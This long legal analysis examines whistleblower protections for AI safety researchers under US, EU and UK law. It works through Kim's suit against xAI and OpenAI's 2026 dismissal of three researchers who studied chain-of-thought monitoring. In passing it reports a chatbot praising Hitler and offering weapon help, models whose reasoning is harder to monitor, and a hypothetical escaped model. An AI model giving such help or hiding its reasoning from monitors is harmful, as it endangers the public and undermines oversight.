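Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of a separate House package, the Great American AI Act, in June. Sayidali and colleagues say that, to an extent, it shares the Senate bill's strengths, which include the reasonable-belief standard, protection for internal and external reports, and a bar on forced arbitration. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the draft was then split into 11 bills, and its safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act. Saxena's account of that act covers risk plans, incident reports and outside reviews but doesn't mention whistleblowers, so the draft's protections for them may not have survived the split.

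The FRONTIER Act could still affect investigators. A developer that broke the act's rules would violate federal law, and employees could report that under S. 1792 if both bills passed. But the act would move frontier safety rules from the states to the federal government. If it displaced all of SB 53 without replacing the whistleblower provisions, covered employees in California would lose protection. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan has been reworking the act so that it overrides only weaker state laws. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would also have displaced SB 53, and the company has said it will revise that wording.

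### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects more kinds of people than any of the American laws. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, trainees, job applicants and shareholders who learn of a breach of EU law through work, as well as colleagues who help them report it. Those who report need reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. They may report inside the company or directly to a public authority, and they may go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the public faces imminent danger.

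The Directive bans retaliation in any form, including threats, transfers of duties and bad performance reviews. Once an employee shows that she reported a breach and suffered harm, the burden of proof shifts to her employer. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it acted on duly justified grounds.

EU countries must also penalize anyone who hinders a report or tries to. This is closer to a ban on interference than anything in the American statutes above, because it covers a manager who blocks a report before the employee has made it. In Ireland, where OpenAI and Anthropic have offices, hindering a report is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison and a fine of up to €250,000. But the Directive protects the act of reporting, so a company that gives an inquiry too little computing power may not have hindered a report.

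The Directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2, 2026. Before that, an employee had to connect her concern to another covered area, such as data protection or product safety. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure them against theft, and report serious incidents. A researcher who reports that her company skipped a risk assessment is reporting a breach. If the company did the assessment and launched the model anyway, her position is weaker, although the Directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules.

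She would bring her claim under national law, because each EU country has its own statute to carry out the Directive. Some of these statutes list the EU laws they cover. Where a list omits the AI Act, an employer could argue that the protection doesn't apply yet.

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can report suspected breaches anonymously in any official EU language, then answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. An employee in San Francisco could also use the tool, but it doesn't protect her if her employer dismisses her, and an American court is unlikely to apply the Directive.

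The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, covers warnings about systemic risks even when no law has been broken. Its safety chapter treats non-retaliation as part of a healthy risk culture. Developers should not dismiss, demote, sue or negatively review someone for giving the authorities information about systemic risks that she reasonably believes is true. They should also tell staff about their whistleblower policy every year and give the people who assess risks enough independence to do so without bias. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined. The code gives employees no right to sue, but the AI Office can ask a signatory whether it kept its commitments.

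Britain never had to adopt the Directive, because it left the EU before the deadline. DeepMind's London staff rely on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which protects a worker who reports that someone's health or safety is in danger.

### One warning under each law

The table applies these laws to a single case. A researcher in San Francisco works for an unlisted developer. She emails her manager that an escaped model will probably kill about 30 people, and the company dismisses her. It has broken no law and has not misled investors.

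| Law | Does it protect her? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | No | The company is listed, and she reports that it misled investors about the danger |
| Dodd-Frank | No | She reports a securities violation to the SEC in writing before the dismissal |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | No, and she could never sue under it | The SEC could act if the company impeded her from contacting it |
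| Federal contractor law | Possibly, if the company has a federal contract and her manager is responsible for addressing misconduct | A clear link between the danger and the contract would help her |
| S. 1792 | Not yet; probably, if Congress passes it | She would also need to believe reasonably that the company's response was inadequate |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | No | She works in an EU country and reports a breach of the AI Act |
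| EU Code of Practice | No | She informs the authorities about a systemic risk, though she still couldn't sue under the code |

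## Proving that the investigation led to the dismissal

A researcher protected by one of these laws still has to show that her report led to her dismissal. Companies rarely write down that they fired someone for reporting a danger, so courts have to infer the reason from evidence such as dates and emails, and they rely on rules about which side loses when the evidence is unclear. Those rules often decide the case, because a company can usually give another reason for the dismissal.

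### What she has to show

A retaliation claim has four parts: the employee engaged in protected activity, the employer knew about it, the employer took an adverse action against her, and the protected activity helped cause that action. A dismissal settles the third part, but the other three are harder to prove.

Investigating alone is usually not enough for the first part, because California's laws protect disclosures, not the investigations behind them. If a company dismisses a researcher because her tests use too much computing power, she probably has no claim, even though her investigation led to her dismissal.

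It is difficult to prove that the employer knew about the report, because the person who signs the dismissal letter may never have seen it. At the trial of Trevor Murray's claim against the bank UBS, the jurors sent the judge a note asking whether "UBS" meant only the person who made the final decision or also people who contributed to it, perhaps just by not fighting for him. The judge told them to consider whether anyone who knew about Murray's reports had affected the decision because of those reports. Under that approach, a vice president who resents a finding can't shield the company by having an unsuspecting personnel manager sign the letter.

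Anonymous reporting makes it harder to prove that the company knew who made the report. If the company works out who used SB 53's internal channel and then denies knowing, the investigator may have little evidence that it knew. If a dismissal looks likely, she may be better off putting her name to the report.

### California's two steps

Wallen Lawson stocked PPG's paint in hardware stores in Southern California. He said his supervisor ordered him to tint slow-selling paint to shades nobody had asked for, so that the stores would have to sell it cheaply and PPG wouldn't have to buy it back. Lawson complained anonymously to the company's ethics hotline twice and told the supervisor he refused to take part. PPG eventually told the supervisor to stop, but let him keep evaluating Lawson. Lawson had also been missing his sales targets, and PPG had put him on an improvement plan. Some months later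 it fired him for failing to meet the plan's goals.

A trial judge rejected Lawson's claim using a test from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), a discrimination case. Under this test, the employee first presents enough evidence to suggest retaliation. The employer then has to offer evidence of a legitimate reason, but doesn't have to prove that this was the real reason. The employee must then prove that the stated reason is a pretext. PPG cited Lawson's poor scores, and he lost without a trial because he couldn't show that they were a pretext.

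Kruger (2022), in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*, held for a unanimous California Supreme Court that the judge had used the wrong test. Section 1102.6 of the Labor Code sets out a different one for claims under section 1102.5:

1. The employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not, that retaliation was a contributing factor in the adverse action.
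2. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. This is the same-action defence, and the evidence must make it highly probable.

The tests differ most when a company had two reasons for a dismissal. As Kruger explained, courts applying *McDonnell Douglas* look for the one true reason, so an employee can lose if the company's reason is genuine. Under section 1102.6, she can meet her burden even if the company had a genuine reason, as long as a retaliatory reason also contributed to the dismissal.

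Suppose a company dismisses a researcher three weeks after she reports that it skipped a test its framework required. The company says it dismissed her for copying confidential logs to a private account, which she did. The jury thinks it 60% likely that her report contributed to the dismissal, and 65% likely that the company would have dismissed her for copying the logs alone. Under *McDonnell Douglas* she would probably lose, because copying the logs was a real reason for the dismissal. Under section 1102.6 she would probably win, because 60% is enough to show that her report contributed, while the company needs "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Courts don't attach a percentage to that standard, but it is well above a bare majority, so 65% is too low.

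PPG objected that this would send too many meritless claims to trial. Kruger answered that an employer can still raise the same-action defence before trial, and that complaints about the standard itself should go to the legislature. PPG's worry is more serious for safety teams, whose members may report possible violations every month. A company can protect itself by recording misconduct when it happens and punishing it consistently, though it will sometimes have to keep a mediocre investigator longer than it would like.

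A covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk under section 1107.1 benefits from a similar shift in the burden of proof, according to LawAI.

### Murray v. UBS and the meaning of cause

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has nearly the same two steps. Murray's case settled one argument about them and started another.

Murray wrote research for UBS's clients on bonds backed by commercial mortgages, and federal rules required him to write it independently. In December 2011 and again in January 2012, he told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to support their business strategies. The supervisor told him not to alienate them, and later recommended removing him from his post despite having recently given him a strong review. UBS dismissed Murray about a month after his second report. Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award* (2025) reports the bank's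 explanation that it was cutting costs and eliminated thousands of jobs.

A jury found for Murray. The Second Circuit, an appeals court, threw out the verdict because the judge hadn't told the jurors that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that a whistleblower must show that his protected activity contributed to the dismissal but need not show "retaliatory intent", which it took to mean something like animus. An employer that treats someone worse because he reported a violation has broken the law even if it bears him no ill will. UBS warned that innocent employers would be liable for ordinary decisions. The Court replied that the same-action defence protects them, because an employer isn't liable if it proves that it would have done the same to an otherwise identical employee who had made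 no report.

This matters for safety investigators because the people who dismiss them may not be angry. An executive could like a researcher and regret losing her, but still dismiss her because her reports to regulators keep delaying launches. Under *Murray*, the executive's regret is not a defence.

California's rule may differ mostly in wording. It sounds stricter because Kruger wrote that section 1102.6 requires proof of retaliatory intent, but Kruger was writing two years before *Murray* and required a retaliatory reason, not hostility. The regretful executive has such a reason, so she would probably be liable in California too.

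UBS still won its objection to the jury instructions. The judge had defined a contributing factor as one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. The Second Circuit held two to one in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025) that this was too broad in two ways. Reporting may tend to get people fired in general without having done so in this case. It may also affect a dismissal without helping to cause it, as when a company consults a lawyer before dismissing a whistleblower in case he sues, which was the court's example.

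The example is persuasive, and a company shouldn't be liable just because it took legal advice. But the new definition may have little effect on most cases, since an investigator who can show that her report influenced the decision-makers can usually argue that it made her dismissal more likely.

The definition now depends on where she sues. The *Murray v. UBS Securities Petition* (2025) counted eight federal appeals courts that had adopted the broader wording, and the Second Circuit's list includes the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. A researcher suing under Sarbanes-Oxley in San Francisco would therefore probably get a more favorable jury instruction than one in New York. The Supreme Court declined to resolve the disagreement in November 2025. A judge ordered a new trial in February 2026, according to Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al* (2026), and the two sides settled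 in March, 14 years after Murray's dismissal.

### The 90-day presumption

Since 2024, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023) has also created a "rebuttable presumption in favor of the employee's claim" if an employer takes a prohibited action within 90 days of the employee's protected activity. The employer then has to answer the claim with evidence, even if the employee has little evidence beyond the dates.

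California's legislature put the presumption in section 98.6 of the Labor Code and in the state's equal pay law. Summaries often exaggerate the law's scope. The National Law Review's *New California Law Makes It Easier for Employees to Establish Retaliation Claims*, for example, wrongly lists section 1102.5 among the sections with the presumption. An investigator who reports a violation can still sue under both 1102.5 and 98.6 and claim the presumption under 98.6, because that section forbids retaliation for conduct described in a group of sections that includes 1102.5.

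It isn't clear that she can do this if she reported a catastrophic danger that broke no law. Section 98.6 refers only to Chapter 5 of the Labor Code, and SB 53's whistleblower rules are in Chapter 5.1, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A court might read section 98.6 to cover Chapter 5.1 as well, but she shouldn't rely on that.

Section 1102.6 places a heavy burden on the employer, but only in claims "brought pursuant to Section 1102.5", and those claims don't carry the presumption in section 98.6. An employee dismissed soon after reporting a violation should therefore plead both section 98.6 and section 1102.5.

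The 90-day window also gives a company a reason to wait until day 91 to dismiss an investigator, though the company would still face the ordinary claim. It gives investigators a reason to report often, because someone who reports a violation every two months is always inside the window, and any dismissal would begin with a presumption against the company. That seems tolerable because the company can rebut the presumption.

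### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, filed a suit in June 2026 that raises most of these questions. The fullest account is *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), written by his lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight. It gives only Kim's side, and xAI may dispute any of it.

Kim says he joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and built the platform the company used to collect training data and evaluate models. In December 2024 xAI promoted him to lead its research tools, and he reported to Jimmy Ba, one of the company's founders. He moved to the safety team full time in July 2025.

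He alleges that he complained to Ba and others from December 2024. He first objected that safety had too few resources. In January he warned that Grok, xAI's chatbot, could help someone make a bomb or a biological weapon. That summer he studied Grok's political and racial bias with Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser. Kim says Ba told them that "AI safety is useless".

In July, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. In August, according to Kim, he reported in writing to the legal department that Grok discriminated against certain racial groups, and Ba received a copy. On Friday, September 12, Kim updated Musk on the safety project. He planned to present it to xAI's leaders the following week, but on Monday evening Ba told him that the project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Kim called Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected that there was no basis for the dismissal.

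Kim makes five claims:

- Retaliation under section 1102.5.
- Retaliation under section 98.6.
- Wrongful termination in violation of public policy.
- Unfair competition, because the dismissal was an unlawful business practice.
- Breach of the duty of good faith that California law reads into every contract, because xAI allegedly dismissed him partly to stop his shares from vesting.

If his account is accurate, knowledge is the easiest part to prove, because he complained to Ba directly and Ba had the written report. The timing is also strong evidence. The 90-day presumption reaches back from September 15 to June 17, so it covers the July warnings and the August report but not the complaints of the previous winter.

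Protected activity is harder to prove. Asking for more safety staff is a disagreement about policy, which section 1102.5 doesn't protect. Kim connects his warnings about weapons to a federal law against distributing information on explosives and weapons of mass destruction, but that law applies only if the distributor knows the recipient intends to use the information for violence, and a chatbot's developer seldom knows that about a user. He connects the bias findings to a section of California's Government Code that describes what "should" happen, so xAI could call it an aspiration rather than a rule.

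His argument that xAI misled consumers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased may be better. He needs only reasonable cause to believe there was a violation. But his lawyers describe his beliefs about the law in more detail than what he told xAI about it, and a jury will want to know whether the August report mentioned any law.

The planned presentation could still count even though he never gave it, because section 1102.5 covers retaliation based on an employer's belief that an employee may disclose a violation. His lawyers plead this as an alternative.

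Ba's remark that the project was "not working out" could help either side. If the project consisted of reporting unlawful discrimination, Ba came close to naming the protected activity as his reason. If he meant that the research was poor, xAI could begin to build a defence, but it would need convincing evidence that it would have dismissed Kim for that alone. Kim also alleges that Ba's reasons kept changing. Kim heard this from Hendrycks, whose testimony could therefore be important. xAI's lawyers may point out that Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that made Kim its president shortly before he sued.

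Part of Kim's own account could hurt his case. He says Musk wanted proper safety testing and told him on September 12 that Ba couldn't name a single rubric xAI used to evaluate its models. A jury might conclude that Ba dismissed Kim for making him look incompetent in front of Musk, which isn't quite the same as retaliating for a report of a violation. Under the contributing-factor test, Kim could still win if both motives played a part.

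Kim has demanded a jury trial, but no formal answer from the defendants and no ruling on his claims is publicly known. xAI and SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* also included no comment from either company, and reported that Ba left xAI in February for the University of Toronto.

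SB 53 doesn't govern the dismissal. The governor signed it on September 29, 2025, two weeks after Kim lost his job, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. California courts presume that a new statute doesn't apply to earlier acts unless the legislature clearly says so. If xAI had dismissed him a year later, he would have had a better claim for the warnings about biological weapons. He was collecting data on catastrophic risks, which probably makes him a covered employee, and he wouldn't have had to identify a broken law. SB 53 would have helped him less with the bias report he was about to present when Ba dismissed him, because its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include discrimination.

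### Getting the job back

The most useful remedy for the investigation is a quick return to work. Section 98.6 entitles employees who win their case to reinstatement and lost wages, but a verdict may take years. By then the model is in use or obsolete, and someone may have deleted the logs. Kim's lawyers don't specifically ask for reinstatement, and he has another job.

A preliminary injunction is faster. Employees who report a violation can seek one under California's general whistleblower rules, and covered employees who report a catastrophic risk can seek one under SB 53. The court can order the company to take the investigator back while the case continues if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, which is less than she must prove at trial. The company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct. An investigator who wants to finish her inquiry should ask for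 an injunction within days, before the company reassigns her work and closes her accounts.

Even then, a judge can restore her job more easily than her influence, because colleagues may avoid her and executives may stop sending her anything sensitive.

### What the claim is worth

Suppose a California company unlawfully dismisses a researcher who earns $400,000 a year. She had worked there for 18 months and had shares worth $4 million, vesting evenly over four years. She is then out of work for 18 months.

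| Remedy | Amount | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Back pay | $600,000 | A similar job after three months would leave $100,000 |
| Unvested shares | $2.5 million | Evidence that she would have left before they vested, or a fall in their value |
| Emotional distress | Whatever the jury decides | Little evidence of harm |
| Civil penalty under section 1102.5 | Up to $10,000 | A less serious violation |
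| Punitive damages | No fixed amount | She needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud |

According to Miller Nash, a law firm, Murray won $653,300 in back pay and $250,000 for non-economic harm, and the court added about $1.77 million for his lawyers' fees and costs, nearly twice the damages. Few people could afford such a case unless the losing employer had to pay the fees, as it does under section 1102.5. American Banker's *UBS ordered to pay $903,000 for firing mortgage market analyst* reported that Murray had asked for at least $3 million. He later lost the award on appeal, and the terms of his settlement aren't public.

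The $10,000 penalty goes to the employee, not the state. A company at SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold takes in that much in less than 11 minutes. LawAI contrasts the penalty with the $1 million maximum for other violations of SB 53. A large developer that breaks its own framework and dismisses the researcher who reports it could therefore face a penalty 100 times larger for breaking the framework than for the dismissal.

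LawAI suggests that private suits could deter companies where the penalty doesn't. Such suits help, but probably not enough. Suppose a company expects one in four dismissed investigators to sue and half of those to win the full $3.1 million in back pay and shares. Its expected cost per dismissal would then be about $390,000 before legal fees. In the invented case of the AI agent, a six-week delay would have cost $30 million, so an executive who cared only about money would still dismiss the investigator.

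Damages are also smallest for the researchers whom other companies most want to hire, because a new salary reduces their loss, even though their warnings may be just as important as anyone else's.

Punitive damages could change this calculation, which is one reason to add a common-law claim for wrongful termination, as Kim did. Public exposure may matter more. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages about a launch, and Kim filed his three days before SpaceX's planned share offering. Still, raising the penalty would be better than relying on a lawsuit to come at a bad time for the company. A maximum penalty of 1% of annual revenue would be at least $5 million for a large developer.

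### Arbitration and unvested shares

Many employment contracts have a clause that requires the employee to take disputes to a private arbitrator. Federal law generally lets employers enforce these clauses against claims under California's whistleblower statutes, although Sarbanes-Oxley claims are exempt. If Kim's agreement with xAI has such a clause, the company could ask the judge to send the case to arbitration, and a jury might never hear it.

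An arbitrator must apply the same burdens of proof as a court and can award the same remedies. California requires the employer to pay any arbitration costs that the employee wouldn't face in court. So a researcher with a good case doesn't necessarily lose money, and she may get a decision sooner than Murray did. But the hearing is private, the exchange of documents is usually narrower, and there is almost no right of appeal. Arbitration removes much of the publicity that makes employees' lawsuits a deterrent. The clause doesn't bind the state's Labor Commissioner, who can investigate a retaliation complaint if the employee files it within a year.

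An investigator with unvested shares can have a reason to stay silent before there is any dispute. If $250,000 of her shares vest in March, she has a strong reason to hold back a report until April, even if the launch is in February. After a dismissal, the same shares are often her largest loss and the hardest to recover. She has to persuade a court that she would have stayed long enough to receive them, even though the company could lawfully have dismissed her for many other reasons. Kim argues that he would have stayed indefinitely. But he also says that most of the safety team left after his dismissal, which xAI could use to argue that he would have left too.

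His good-faith claim is a second, probably weaker, way to seek the shares. California courts won't use the duty of good faith to turn an at-will job into a secure one, though they may apply it when an employer dismisses an employee to avoid paying what the employee has already earned. Unvested shares are hard to describe as earned. An investigator with enough bargaining power can avoid this problem by negotiating, when she is hired, for her shares to vest immediately if the company dismisses her without cause.

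## Testing the employer's stated reason: OpenAI's dismissals of 2026

When a dismissal is disputed, the company will give a reason for it, and the investigator will usually call that reason a pretext. OpenAI says the three safety researchers it dismissed in the autumn of 2026 had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say OpenAI punished them for putting safety first. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter, but the existing record is enough to test parts of each account.

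### Seven tests for pretext

An employer's reason can be bad without being a pretext. In *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), a discrimination case, the California Supreme Court said that an employer's true reasons need not have been wise or correct. A company that sincerely but wrongly believes a researcher leaked a design therefore has an honest reason for dismissing her.

If an employer lies about why it dismissed someone, the lie can be strong evidence that the real reason was unlawful. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), a 57-year-old factory supervisor had been dismissed, supposedly for keeping poor attendance records, but had evidence that his records were accurate. The U.S. Supreme Court held that jurors who disbelieve an employer's reason may infer that it was hiding an unlawful one. They don't have to, because an employer may also lie to hide a lawful motive. For example, an executive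 who dismisses a researcher because he finds her tiresome, but blames her data handling, has lied without necessarily breaking a whistleblower law.

Courts have no fixed checklist, but these seven tests cover most of the evidence that matters:

1. A specific reason in writing. California doesn't generally require an at-will employer to explain a dismissal. But a letter that names the rule, the act and the date lets the employee answer it, and makes the reason hard to replace later.
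2. A reason that stays the same. Jurors may treat a changing explanation as a sign of pretext. Adding detail is harmless, but switching from "poor performance" to "leaking" is not.
3. Equal treatment. In *Earl v. Nielsen Media Research* (2011), a recruiter dismissed for breaking company procedures won the right to a trial, partly because younger recruiters had kept their jobs after similar breaches.
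4. Clear rules known beforehand. A company that tolerates a practice for a year and then dismisses someone for it should be able to explain what changed.
5. A proportionate sanction. Severity alone proves little, but a dismissal where the company would normally give a warning suggests that something else was going on.
6. An independent decision-maker. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a personnel executive dismissed an Army reservist after his supervisors, who resented his military duties, had accused him of misconduct. The Supreme Court held that the hospital could be liable even if the executive bore him no ill will.
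7. Timing. A dismissal soon after a report suggests retaliation, while one soon after the company discovers misconduct suggests a genuine reason. It looks bad if a company takes an old offense seriously only after the employee has reported something.

In a case under section 1102.5, a weak reason for dismissing an employee is evidence that retaliation contributed to the dismissal. It also makes the same-action defence harder for the employer to prove.

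### From the Hugging Face inquiry to the dismissals

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were known for research on chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the notes a model writes while it works through a problem. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, they led a paper that urged companies to preserve the ability to monitor models this way. Jasmine Wang, a co-author, became a program manager on OpenAI's safety team. The three researchers' letter credits her with coining "pacing", meaning slowing the most advanced AI so that safety work can keep up. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a call for such a slowdown. The researchers claimed that nearly 400 of the signatories worked at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*.

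That summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid new designs in which models reason for longer while writing less down. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He told The Wall Street Journal that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He said he also gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI authorized him to speak with Greenblatt about it.

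Greenblatt also worked on the Hugging Face inquiry, as a METR contractor helping to read the agents' logs. Korbak, as METR's technical contact, wrote to him through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, names Balesni as the other dismissed researcher who worked on the investigation and mentions no role for Wang. METR published its report in late August.

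On September 1, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the Signal chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had set those chats to disappear. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

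Because the messages disappeared, OpenAI couldn't check what the researchers had sent, and the researchers couldn't use the messages to show that they had sent nothing secret.

About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The Journal broke the news on October 1, and OpenAI said that day that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures".

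### The letter, the reply and the questions from Congress

The researchers answered on October 8 with a four-page public letter. They denied being The Information's source and said they had acted "within the working norms of the time", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They wrote that board members and senior executives had known about and discussed their outside contacts. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to let its safety staff talk with the wider field. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside organizations.

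OpenAI replied the next day in a statement, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full. The company said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It agreed that the industry should preserve the ability to monitor models, and said contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready. It declined to argue the individual cases in public.

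Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Sam Altman on October 29. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the members asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested a promise that it wouldn't dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. The letter contained 11 sets of questions and set a deadline of November 13. No answer from OpenAI is publicly known, nor is any lawsuit or formal complaint by the three.

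California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the safety of its testing, not over the dismissals. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab has found, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

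The same day, OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside assessors, which was the closest thing to a policy change. Apollo Research's terms include a list of employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told critics of these limits that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

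The new terms give the researchers some of the clarity they asked for. An employee in Korbak's position would know more exactly whom he may talk to, though the list may be short. But the researchers also wanted more contact. Mowshowitz quoted Balesni's complaint that outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left, despite Altman's pledge.

### Three dismissals with different reasons

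OpenAI has mostly explained the dismissals as a group, but the researchers report hearing different explanations in private. One dismissal could have been fair even if another was not.

Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and a guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says he was told orally, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He later told the Journal that the reason was contact with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". These versions are compatible, since Greenblatt was working for METR and Korbak wrote to him partly on Signal.

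Korbak replies that talking to METR was his job. That is a good answer if OpenAI objected to the conversations, but a weaker one if it objected to his use of Signal. An employer can reasonably require staff to discuss sensitive work on systems where it can later check what they sent. Still, many companies would respond to the use of an unapproved app by telling staff to stop using it. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that Signal wasn't approved but also wasn't the sole reason for the dismissals. Any other reasons for dismissing Korbak aren't public.

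Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies it. A lot depends on the copy of the proposal he gave Greenblatt. If OpenAI authorized him to share it and it contains no secrets, that part of the accusation fails. But permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt might not have covered giving him a copy, and Balesni could have misjudged which details were sensitive. Someone who knows Astra's design could compare the internal version with Greenblatt's copy in an afternoon.

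OpenAI told Wang that she was dismissed for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, which has no obvious connection to METR. She says the company gave her the access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked nearly a year ago. In September, by her account, she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. If so, the objection must be to how she used it. Mail logs should show how often she opened the inbox and what she read, which would help test the company's claim of repeated access against her account of one mistake. Her request to the IT department to remove the access should also have a date.

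It looks odd that OpenAI dismissed three people at the same hour for different offenses. This could be innocent, since a search for one leak may turn up other misconduct, and a company worried about leaks would want to close everyone's accounts at once. OpenAI may instead have chosen three outspoken employees first and then looked for something against each. The records of the leak investigation would show whether OpenAI had grounds to suspect each of them before it asked for their phones.

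### The case for OpenAI

OpenAI has published few details, but it has a reasonable case, partly because model designs are worth protecting. Even Anthropic, which gives METR wider access than OpenAI does, tells its staff not to share model architectures. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information in OpenAI's investigation concerned the architecture of its infrastructure.

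There is also a safety argument for secrecy. If a design makes models more powerful and harder to monitor, publicizing it may help competitors copy it. Pachocki worried about setting off an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. Someone who shares the three researchers' fears about such models should want the details to stay secret too.

The threat of spying is real, and it gives OpenAI good reason to worry about unapproved messaging apps. On October 13 the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, whom it accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reported that OpenAI had already moved a quarter of its production engineers to improving security in August. But if security had been as lax as employees told the newspaper, staff may also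 have got used to practices that OpenAI had never punished.

OpenAI also told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three researchers had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. If that is right, they may have published only the less serious accusations, or they may not know what the others are. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI never said whether it had told them about the additional breach.

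OpenAI says it generally keeps individual employment matters private. This is a sensible policy, because publishing an accusation against a named researcher could ruin her career, and could lead to a defamation suit if the accusation is false. But privacy doesn't explain why OpenAI wouldn't give the researchers themselves a written account. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them. This is the weakest point in OpenAI's defense, because the company could send each of them a private letter.

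OpenAI's treatment of other dissenters helps its case. If hundreds of its employees had signed the July letter, it would be hard to argue that OpenAI dismissed people simply for wanting a slowdown. Korbak himself had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI also went ahead with an agreement with METR, which has since hired Greenblatt. The agreement makes it less likely that OpenAI wanted to shut out independent evaluators altogether, though it could still have wanted to get rid of these three.

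### Results of the tests

"Met" means the public evidence supports OpenAI on that test, and "failed" means it counts against the company. The table includes a note wherever the only evidence is a researcher's word.

| Test | Korbak | Balesni | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific written reason | Failed, on his account | Failed, on his account | Failed, on her account, though the spoken reason was fairly specific |
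| Same reason over time | Unknown. He heard only about METR, and OpenAI later mentioned wider misconduct by the group | Met so far. The private and public reasons both concern sensitive information | Unknown. OpenAI cited repeated access, then said the access itself wasn't a problem |
| Equal treatment | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Clear rules beforehand | Unknown. Signal wasn't approved, but he calls disappearing messages standard practice | Unknown. It depends on what OpenAI authorized | Met. Nobody needs a written rule to know not to read an executive's private mail |
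| Proportionate sanction | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown. Dismissal would be harsh for one mistake but not for repeated snooping |
| Independent decision-maker | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Timing | Unknown. It fits both accounts | Unknown. It fits both accounts |

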